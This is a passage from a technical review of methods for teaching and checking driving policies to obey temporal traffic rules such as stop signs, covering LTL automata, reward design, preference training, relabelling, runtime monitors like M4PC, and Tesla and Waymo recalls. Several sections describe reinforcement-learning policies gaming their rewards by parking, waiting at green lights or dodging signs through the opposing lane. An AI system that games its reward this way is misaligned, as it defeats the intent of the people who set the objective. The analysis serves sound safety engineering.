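The relaxed version's gain in route completion over plain PPO is too large to be chance. But the version that penalized only collisions did about as well, so the gain may not come from temporal logic. The relaxed version's final multiplier also rounded to 0.00, so the rules had almost no influence by the end of training.

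The rules in the CARLA test cover collisions, leaving the road, crossing lane markings, heading, weaving, speeding and jerky steering. Weaving and jerky steering take more than one frame to detect, but none of the rules requires one event to happen before another, and the paper doesn't report stop-sign violations. Monitoring the rules added little training time in CARLA, where PPO-LTL took less than 1% longer to train than PPO.

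PPO-LTL was also trained for only 100,000 steps. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) report that earlier work on PPO for driving used 1 to 10 million samples, and they trained their own policy on 300 million. The short training may explain why even the best PPO-LTL policy completed less than a quarter of its routes.

### Rewarding one projected action

Reinforcement learning doesn't make a rule temporal if the reward depends on only one frame. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes an image, the car's state and a navigation instruction and outputs throttle, steering and a written explanation. After ordinary imitation learning, they refined it with three rules from the UK Highway Code, on safe speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians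 and cyclists.

For each recorded frame, the training program samples four actions close to the model's output. A simple vehicle model projects where each action would take the car over a short time, and a logic program scores +1 for each rule obeyed and −1 for each rule broken. The reward is the average score over the rules that apply, plus a bonus of up to 0.05, minus the squared difference from the recorded driver's action.

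Suppose only the rule on giving way applies. Two of the sampled actions slow the car and two don't, and in each pair the squared differences from the driver are 0.05 and 0.15. The rewards are 1.00, 0.90, −1.05 and −1.15, with an average of −0.075. In Dr. GRPO, the simplest of the three training methods tested, an action's advantage is its reward minus this average, which gives 1.075, 0.975, −0.975 and −1.075. The method doesn't need a critic, but if all four actions break the rule, subtracting the average cancels the penalty and the model learns nothing from it.

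On about 3,600 held-out images, the share of rule checks passed rose from 92.9% after imitation to 97.6% with Dr. GRPO, averaged over three seeds. The model went from never slowing down when it had to give way to always doing so. Compliance with the speed rule on icy roads rose from 43.6% to 100%. The starting figure was low because the recorded driver had often gone too fast on ice. Following distance barely improved.

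The results don't show how much of the gain came from the rules. Refinement also continued to train the model on the recorded driver's actions, and the model's average throttle error fell from 47% to 19%. Dagda and colleagues don't report results for a model given the same extra imitation training without the rules. They retrained the model with one rule missing at a time. Leaving out the rule on giving way raised violations of that rule from 0% to 6.1%, but leaving out the speed rule raised them almost as much, to 5.4%.

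All three rules evaluate one frame and one proposed action. The give-way rule tests whether the action slows the car, regardless of what the car did earlier. A stop-sign rule in this form would have the same fault as T4PC's brake rule, unless the logic program also received the automaton state.

The tests used recorded frames, so they can't show whether the refined model would reach its destination. On straight roads, it chose to brake 38.7% of the time and accelerate 4% of the time, compared with about 30% and 10% for the other two refined models. Dagda and colleagues plan to test the model in control of a car.

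### Rewards computed from whole traces

Other recent work uses robustness as the reward, so a driver who nearly complies scores better than one who doesn't try. For the requirement to stop at some point under the sign, robustness depends on the lowest speed so far. In the earlier example, the speeds are 6, 4, 2.5, 3 and 5 metres per second, so the lowest speed so far is 6, 4, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5. A program could reward each drop in the lowest speed as it happens, giving 2 in the second frame, 1.5 in the third and nothing afterwards. The policy would then benefit from slowing down even if it never stopped.

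Checking this rule requires remembering only one number, but nested operators with time limits can require several seconds of past signals. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that adding this history to the policy's input makes the problem intractable for long, complicated formulas. They use automata to store only what the formula requires and to give a reward at each step. Their policies satisfied the formulas more often than policies trained on earlier robustness rewards.

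*Reward machines* can also add memory to such formulas. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) does this in highway-env, a simple simulator in which the agent chooses among changing lanes, speeding up, slowing down and doing nothing. One of its formulas detects whether a car is too close in front at a single moment, and the reward machine keeps track of what happened before.

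Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, worked with recorded German motorway traffic. They trained a critic on the robustness of three traffic rules, with a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second. A conventional planner then proposed two-second trajectories and chose among them partly by the critic's estimate of what would follow.

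One rule requires the car to be in the rightmost lane where overtaking is banned. A single frame can show a violation, but the mistake happens earlier, when the car starts to pass a long truck and can't get back in time. A planner that looks only two seconds ahead doesn't predict this. The baseline began to avoid the left lane 50 metres before the sign, the limit of its sign detection, while the trained critic began at about 70 metres. The critic also gave lower values to positions further left, from which the car needs longer to move over.

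This is useful evidence that a critic can trace a violation to earlier decisions. But Huang and colleagues show it mostly through maps of the critic's estimates for a few scenes, and they don't report how often the car broke each rule. They also had to add a reward for progress. Without it, the value of a situation fell as the car approached its destination, because fewer steps remained to collect rewards.

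### Ranking outputs by the rules they satisfy

An engineer can also compare two outputs and train the policy to prefer the better one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2024) applied this to Llama 2, a language model that wrote instructions for tasks such as turning right at a traffic light. A program turned each set of instructions into an automaton that chooses the car's actions. A model checker, which searches every possible sequence of events in a simplified world, counted how many of 15 rules the automaton satisfied.

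In one set of instructions, the car checks the light, then traffic from the left, then pedestrians, and then turns. Model checking showed that the light could turn red and another car could arrive from the left while the car was checking for pedestrians. A human reviewer could easily miss this.

For each task, the program ranked pairs of answers by the number of rules satisfied. Yang and colleagues trained the model on about 3,000 pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ is

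−ln σ(β[ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here π₀ is the model before this training, β is a constant and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one. The share of rules satisfied rose from about 60% to 90%.

When no simplified world is available, the method can run the instructions in CARLA and check the resulting traces. Yang and colleagues found that all five rules they tested there were satisfied more often after training, including one about stop signs:

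G(stop sign → F stop)

This formula is much weaker than the stop rule, because a car that drives past the sign and stops at a red light five minutes later satisfies it. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, G(intersection → F green), which a car can satisfy by entering on red as long as the light later turns green.

Counting how many rules a controller obeys also treats every rule as equally important, so a controller that hits pedestrians but obeys the other 14 rules would rank above one that breaks two minor rules. A controller that only stops would satisfy all five rules tested in CARLA, so the set of rules also needs a goal, such as eventually turning right.

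The same loss could train a driving policy that assigns probabilities to its actions. The rolling car and the earlier car that brakes at the last moment share their first four frames. If the monitor ranks the car that stops higher, the terms for those frames cancel in the loss, so training begins to distinguish the drives at frame 5, where one brakes and the other accelerates. If two drives differed from the start, the loss would change the probabilities of many actions unrelated to the stop.

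### Relabelling a violating rollout

A planner that obeys the rule can turn a violation into ordinary imitation data by supplying the action the policy should have taken in each frame. The result depends on how much the planner changes the policy's actions. The next table compares a planner that overrides the policy's action only when that action would make a violation unavoidable with one that always brakes steadily towards the line. Accelerations are in metres per second squared.

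| Frame | Distance and speed | Rolling car's action | Target from the planner that steps in late | Target from steady braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 m, 6 m/s | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 m, 2 m/s | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 3 m, 2 m/s | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 5 | 1 m, 2 m/s | +2 | −2 | −2 |

With either planner, the squared error in frame 5 is (2 + 2)² = 16, and backpropagation can use it directly. The policy still needs the automaton state as an input, because the lawful target for the same frame of the stopping trace is +2.

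Luo and colleagues used this kind of relabelling to reduce collisions with pedestrians. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) had earlier applied it in CARLA to the temporal rule that a car that leaves its lane must return within five seconds. The policy drove around a roundabout with a patch of ice. Before each action, a safety controller checked whether the car could still obey the rule afterwards, and replaced the action if it could not. The policy then trained on the resulting drives, and the process repeated until the controller no longer intervened.

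Training directly on these drives made the policy copy the controller's abrupt braking. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a step that adjusts the safe drives to resemble the original policy's driving as closely as the rule allows. The distance in the table is the car's average distance from the middle of the lane.

| Driver on the icy roundabout | Average speed | Lowest speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
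| Original policy | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m |
| Original policy with safety controller | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m |
| Policy trained on the controller's drives | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m |
| Policy trained on the adjusted drives | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m |

With the ice removed, the policy trained on the unadjusted drives still steered inwards at that spot and briefly left its lane, while the other policy stayed in its lane. The experiment covered one roundabout without traffic, and the policies received the car's position and speed instead of camera images.

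Relabelling moves the slow computation from driving to training. The safety controller took 0.39 seconds to find an action, but the car needed a new one every 0.03 seconds. The trained network took 0.0003 seconds.

### What each method needs, and how a policy can cheat

The last row of the table is the method from the previous section, included for comparison.

| Method | Source of training data | Derivative through the rule | Expert or planner | Bad driving that scores well |
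|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty from the automaton | Many rollouts in a simulator | No | No | Parking or avoiding signs |
| Score for one projected action | Recorded frames and a vehicle model | No | Recorded driver | Braking too often |
| Ranking by rules satisfied | Several outputs per task, with a model checker or simulator | No | No | Satisfying only the easy rules |
| Relabelling | Rollouts | No | Planner that obeys the rule | Copying the planner's faults |
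| Smoothed rule | Rollouts with a differentiable vehicle model | Yes | No | Rolling slowly enough to count as stopped |

Bouton and colleagues restricted their car's actions partly because they expected a reward that matches a temporal formula to be hard to design. Parking is the simplest way to exploit a penalty for violations, but rewards meant to encourage good driving can also teach bad driving. Jaeger and colleagues found that a car trained with a popular CARLA reward, which rewards it in every frame for travelling at the right speed, sometimes learned to wait at green lights. The right speed at a red light is zero, so the car could collect easy rewards by waiting for the next red. With larger training batches, the policy learned not to drive at all on many routes.

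Jaeger and colleagues reward only the percentage of the route completed in each step, reduce that reward for minor infractions and end the drive after a major one. A parked car earns nothing, and no car can earn more than 100 points. If entering S4 ended the drive, a car that ran a stop sign halfway along the route would earn 50 points, so it would earn more by stopping. But a car that ran a sign in the last 1% of the route would lose at most 1 point, so the engineer would need to add a fixed penalty. Jaeger and colleagues add one for collisions and red lights, but keep it small so that, early in training, it doesn't discourage the policy from starting to drive.

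A policy can also avoid the rule without parking, by moving the car into the opposing lane early enough that hasStop never becomes true. The automaton then accepts the drive, so preventing this requires a separate penalty for driving in the opposing lane.

Reinforcement learning is also more likely than imitation to exploit gaps in the formula, such as one that lets a car stop well short of the line. Human drivers have little reason to stop 8 metres before the line on an empty road and then roll across it, so a policy that copies them is unlikely to do so. A reward based only on progress and the automaton's output is no higher for a proper stop at the line. Engineers who use reinforcement learning should therefore close these gaps before training.

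## Counting violations with the automaton and correcting the car as it drives

The automaton can also test a policy after training. It runs alongside the car as a *monitor* and needs only the values of hasStop and isStopped at each frame, so it works with any driving system, including one the engineer can't retrain.

In Toledo's version, one program builds a scene graph of the car's surroundings and adds the car's speed and latest output. A second program reads the propositions from the graph and updates the automaton. If the new state is S4, the monitor reports a violation.

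### Three driving systems on ten routes

Toledo monitored TCP, Interfuser and LAV, the three systems at the top of CARLA's leaderboard in June 2022. LAV plans waypoints from three camera images and a lidar scan. Each system drove ten routes in one simulated town. Fifteen monitors checked nine rules, with three of the rules each checked at three different settings.

Building a scene graph took 288 milliseconds on average and checking all the rules took another 67, so Toledo ran the monitors at two frames per second. The graphs came from the simulator's records, so they contained no perception errors. The table gives the number of routes, out of ten, on which each system broke some of the rules.

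| Rule | Interfuser | TCP | LAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop rule | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Stay out of the opposing lane | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Don't stop without a reason | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Clear a junction within 5 seconds | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Clear a junction within 10 seconds | 5 | 0 | 6 |

The systems broke the stop rule on 22 of the 30 drives. They may have run more than 22 signs, because Toledo counted only the first violation on each route.

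Nearly half of the 17 reports of stopping without a reason came from the wording of the rule rather than bad driving. Toledo examined the reports and found four in which the car was waiting behind a stopped vehicle more than 7 metres ahead, too far away to count under the rule. In another four, a traffic light was just changing from red. The car had no good reason to stop in the other nine. Toledo doesn't give a similar breakdown for the 22 stop-rule violations.

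The monitor reported stop-rule violations on seven of Interfuser's ten routes, but CARLA's own scoring recorded no stop-sign infractions for Interfuser in Toledo's later tests on the same routes. Those tests used retrained versions of Interfuser, which may explain part of the difference.

The two counts also use different definitions. hasStop is true when a stop line controls the lane, and junctions with traffic lights often have stop lines too. If the scene graph included those lines, the monitor would have reported a violation whenever a car drove through on green. An engineer would have to examine the seven traces to find out whether this happened.

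### How a count can mislead

Even a correct formula gives wrong counts if the frames are too far apart. Suppose a driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared, stops for an instant and pulls away at the same rate. The car's speed is below 0.1 metres per second for only 0.1 seconds, half of it while slowing down and half while speeding up.

If a car stops for a tenth of a second, a monitor that checks two frames per second has a 0.1/0.5 = 20% chance of catching a frame during the stop. It would report four out of five such stops as violations. At this rate, it is certain to detect only stops that last at least half a second. At 20 frames per second, it would detect all of the tenth-of-a-second stops.

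But a higher frame rate gives a perception network more chances to miss the sign, and one miss during the approach is enough for a false violation. Suppose the network misses the sign in 2% of frames, independently, and the car approaches for four seconds. At two frames per second, that is eight frames, and the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.98⁸ = 15%

At 20 frames per second, it is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰ = 80%, so the monitor would report most lawful stops as violations.

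An engineer could treat the sign as gone only after two missed frames in a row. This would reduce the false alarms to about 0.3% at two frames per second and 3% at 20, but a stop past the line would still count for one more frame. The improvement would be smaller in practice because misses tend to come in groups, for example when a lorry hides the sign for a second. A program that remembers the position of the stop line could handle these longer gaps.

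Toledo has tested monitoring on real images, though not for the stop rule. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, produced scene graphs for recorded Waymo drives. Monitors using these graphs found 74% to 100% of the true violations of speed and distance rules. The graphs gave the positions of vehicles, people and bicycles but left out lanes and signs, so they couldn't supply hasStop.

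A low count can also mean that the rule never applied. A drive without stop signs satisfies the formula, and the monitor accepts a drive in which the perception network never detects a sign.

The share of routes with a violation doesn't show what share of signs the car ran, because it leaves out how many signs the car met on each route. If TCP met one sign on each route, violations on eight routes out of ten would mean that it ran 80% of the signs. If it met five signs on each route and ran each one independently with the same probability p, then 1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.8, so p ≈ 28%.

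A short record without violations is weak evidence that a policy obeys the rule. A policy that runs each stop sign with probability p gets through 50 signs without a violation with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰. This is 5% when p = 5.8%, so a policy with no violations at 50 signs could still have a violation rate near 6%. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same 95% confidence, the policy would have to pass 299 signs without a violation, and to rule out a rate above 0.1%, it would have to pass 2,995. These figures assume that the approaches are independent, an assumption that fails if the car repeatedly drives past the same few signs.

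### What a test should report

The next table compares two invented policies over 50 drives each.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Signs met | 200 | 80 |
| Stops made before the line | 180 | 68 |
| Signs run | 20 | 12 |
| Share of signs run | 10% | 15% |
| Average share of route completed | 96% | 41% |

Policy B ran fewer signs only because it encountered fewer. It was more likely to run any given sign, and it usually failed to reach its destination. It would rank first if policies were compared only by their number of violations.

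The report should also include collisions and other infractions, since obeying one rule might lead a policy to break another. Recording where the car stopped would help too, because the automaton accepts a stop 8 metres short of the line.

An engineer should also train several networks and report the result for each. Suppose five networks trained in the same way run 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 28% of stop signs. The average is 8%, but a car uses only one network, and none of these has a rate close to 8%. The T4PC network that Toledo picked at random, for example, did worse than the T4PC averages.

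Results for recent models are hard to judge by these standards. For example, AutoVLA's 90% stopping rate in Luo and colleagues' 2026 tests comes from plans for only ten approaches. Even if the approaches were independent, nine stops out of ten would be consistent with a true rate from about 55% to almost 100%.

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of the violations, which can show whether a car stopped in the wrong place or created a danger. A monitor's count doesn't show this difference.

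### Correcting the output before the car acts

A monitor reports a violation only after it has happened. Toledo's M4PC (Monitoring for Property Conformance) tries to prevent violations by changing the driving system's output. Its rules have the same form as T4PC's, and it works in four steps:

1. UniAD, a perception network, finds lanes and objects in images from several cameras.
2. A program turns these into a scene graph.
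3. The monitor identifies the rules whose conditions are true.
4. M4PC finds the outputs that all of those rules allow. If the system's output isn't among them, M4PC replaces it with the nearest one that is.

For stop signs, M4PC uses the two frame-level substitutes from T4PC. Suppose a car driven by TCP is moving when it is 6 metres from a stop sign, and TCP outputs a steering value of 0.05 and an acceleration of 0.30. The brake rule allows only an acceleration of −1, so M4PC changes the acceleration to −1 and leaves the steering at 0.05.

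M4PC doesn't need access to the driving system's weights, so it can correct systems such as Pylot, which has separate modules for perception, planning and control.

Toledo tested M4PC on TCP with one ordinary network and one T4PC network. Each row of the table covers 50 drives, five on each of ten routes. "Perfect" means the scene graph came from the simulator's records. The last four columns are averages per drive.

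| Version of TCP | Scene graph | Stop signs run | Vehicle collisions | Times blocked | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | – | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 76.86 |
| T4PC | – | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 78.23 |
| M4PC, 2 checks per second | Perfect | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 87.16 |
| M4PC, 2 checks per second | UniAD | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 79.99 |
| M4PC, 1 check per second | UniAD | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 73.00 |
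| T4PC and M4PC, 2 checks per second | Perfect | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 95.31 |
| T4PC and M4PC, 2 checks per second | UniAD | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 80.73 |

With UniAD and two checks per second, M4PC reduced the number of signs the car ran from 55 to 10 across the 50 drives. That drop is almost five standard errors if we treat the drives as independent. With one check per second, TCP ran 42 signs. The drop from 55 is only about 1.1 standard errors, so it could be chance.

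The slower rate is closer to what a real car could achieve. M4PC takes 0.84 seconds per check, including 0.79 seconds for UniAD, so it can't run more than 1.19 times per second. Toledo could test two checks per second because the simulator pauses its clock while M4PC computes.

An example shows why the checking rate matters. Suppose a car enters the 10-metre zone at 8 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 4 metres to stop. With two checks per second, the car travels at most 4 metres into the zone before the first check, which leaves at least 6 metres for braking. With one check per second, it may travel up to 8 metres before the first check, and in a quarter of approaches it will have less than the 4 metres it needs to stop.

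On a real road, the delay would also prevent the car from stopping in time. At that speed, the car would travel 6.7 metres while M4PC processed the images, leaving at most 3.3 metres for braking.

Lengthening the zone to about 18 metres would leave enough room for an emergency stop. In the worst case, the car would travel for 0.84 seconds before the next check began and another 0.84 seconds before the command arrived, covering 13.4 metres, and would then need 4 metres to brake. Gentler braking would need an even longer zone, but UniAD becomes less accurate with distance.

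### Collisions and blocked cars

With UniAD's scene graphs and two checks per second, TCP's vehicle collisions rose from 0.10 to 0.22 per drive. Toledo attributes this to the choice of rules, which didn't cover collisions. But M4PC with perfect scene graphs used the same rules and had 0.04 collisions per drive, so perception errors are a more likely explanation. The rise is only about 1.3 standard errors, though, and may be due to chance.

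Blocked cars are a clearer side effect with Interfuser, which Toledo corrected using four rules about traffic lights and obstacles. Interfuser's car was never blocked without M4PC, but with M4PC it was blocked in 13 of 50 drives using perfect scene graphs and 7 of 50 using scene graphs from UniAD.

Toledo found that pedestrians and cyclists often got stuck in front of the car. The uncorrected Interfuser would push slowly forward, hit them and continue, while the corrected version waited. M4PC made the car safer but could not plan a route around the obstacle.

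That explanation doesn't apply to TCP, whose two rules concerned only stop signs. Its blocked drives rose from zero to about four in 50, possibly because the brake rule requires full braking even when the car is pulling away after a lawful stop.

Pylot had no such side effect: it was blocked once in 50 drives without M4PC and never with it. M4PC reduced the number of stop signs Pylot ran from 0.44 per drive to 0.24 with UniAD's scene graphs and to zero with perfect ones.

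### Correcting a temporal rule

M4PC could replace its two substitutes for the stop rule with the rule itself, but the automaton doesn't specify what the car should do. Toledo points out that the right correction for a temporal rule depends on the monitor's state and on what has already happened. Toledo leaves to future work how to turn monitor states into limits on the output.

The earlier braking rule for S3 already provides such a limit for the stop rule. An engineer could recompute it at each check and have M4PC enforce it as an ordinary interval. This solves the problem for the stop rule, but every other temporal rule would need its own limits.

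A more general approach, *shielding*, replaces an action only if that action would leave the car too little chance of obeying the rule. Bouton and colleagues' restriction on actions and Zhou and colleagues' safety controller both work this way.

The next table compares the three kinds of correction on frames from the rolling and stopping traces. Accelerations are in metres per second squared, and full braking is −8.

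| Situation | Car's choice | M4PC's brake rule | Braking rule for S3 | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling car, 5 m from the line at 2 m/s | 0 | −8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Rolling car, 1 m from the line at 2 m/s | +2 | −8 | −2 | −2 |
| Stopping car pulling away, 1 m from the line at 2 m/s | +2 | −8 | +2 | +2 |

The shield interferes least, but it needs a model of the traffic and intervenes late. The braking rule needs only speed and distance. M4PC's brake rule doesn't need an exact distance or a record of the stop, but it brakes too hard and interferes with lawful driving.

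These methods also get their information from different sources. Toledo and colleagues describe REDriver, another method for correcting a car as it drives, as relying on the driving system's own perception output. This avoids running a second perception network. But if the driving system misses a stop sign, a corrector that uses the same output will miss it too. M4PC's separate network might still detect the sign, and it also lets M4PC correct systems like TCP that output only steering and acceleration.

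### Tesla's rolling stops

A car may also run stop signs because its maker designed it to. In October 2020, Tesla added a "rolling stop" function to a test version of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, the function let a car go through an all-way stop without stopping completely if certain conditions were met. Hill (2022) reports that there were seven conditions and a speed limit of 5.6 miles per hour.

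That is 2.5 metres per second. The automaton would detect the violation, but at such a low speed a loss on single frames would miss it unless the loss also penalized some lawful driving.

Tesla recalled the software in January 2022. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covers 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function and planned to disable it through a software update starting in early February. *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign*, a page of recall data, now lists the recall as 100% complete.

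Incomplete stops remained a problem after the recall. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with the same test software because the software could behave unsafely around intersections (Fortune, 2023). The recall notice listed failing to come to a complete stop as one example.

*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports a later fatal crash in New Jersey. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on when the car ran the sign, but this doesn't establish why the car failed to stop.

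### Waymo cars and school buses

Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped for school buses but then set off too early. In Texas, a driver approaching a school bus displaying its stop signals must stop and remain stopped. The stop formula can't express the requirement to remain stopped, because a single stop satisfies the formula.

Let busStop mean that a school bus with active stop signals is ahead. The missing requirement is

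G((busStop ∧ isStopped ∧ X busStop) → X isStopped)

A car at rest must stay at rest if the signals are still on in the next frame. A policy needs less memory for this rule than for the stop rule, because the current frame shows whether a stationary car may go. M4PC could enforce it by forbidding acceleration while the car is at rest and the signals are on.

The scene graph would have to include the bus's signals. Ramdhan and colleagues add them by asking a multimodal language model whether the bus's stop sign is out in each frame. They give the Waymo incidents as an example of what their method could find in driving logs.

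NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about one incident. According to NHTSA, the car first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm, near students who were getting off.

Waymo gave its own explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025). Its software included features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars yielding to a school bus then moved off because the software calculated that they might be in the way.

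The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, it updated all the affected cars to keep the software from prioritizing staying out of the way over staying stopped.

The 12 citations can't be turned into a violation rate, because the recall report doesn't give the number of stopped school buses the cars met. They also undercount the violations, since the first known incident, in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then proceeded, didn't lead to a citation.

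More incidents followed the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

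A monitor that set busStop from the assistant's answer would have reported no violation, but the bus's own cameras recorded one. This shows why it is useful to check a car against an independent source. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published the report in March.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school-bus incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). The inquiry will assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

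At the end of November, Waymo issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One of the faults was that cars failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).
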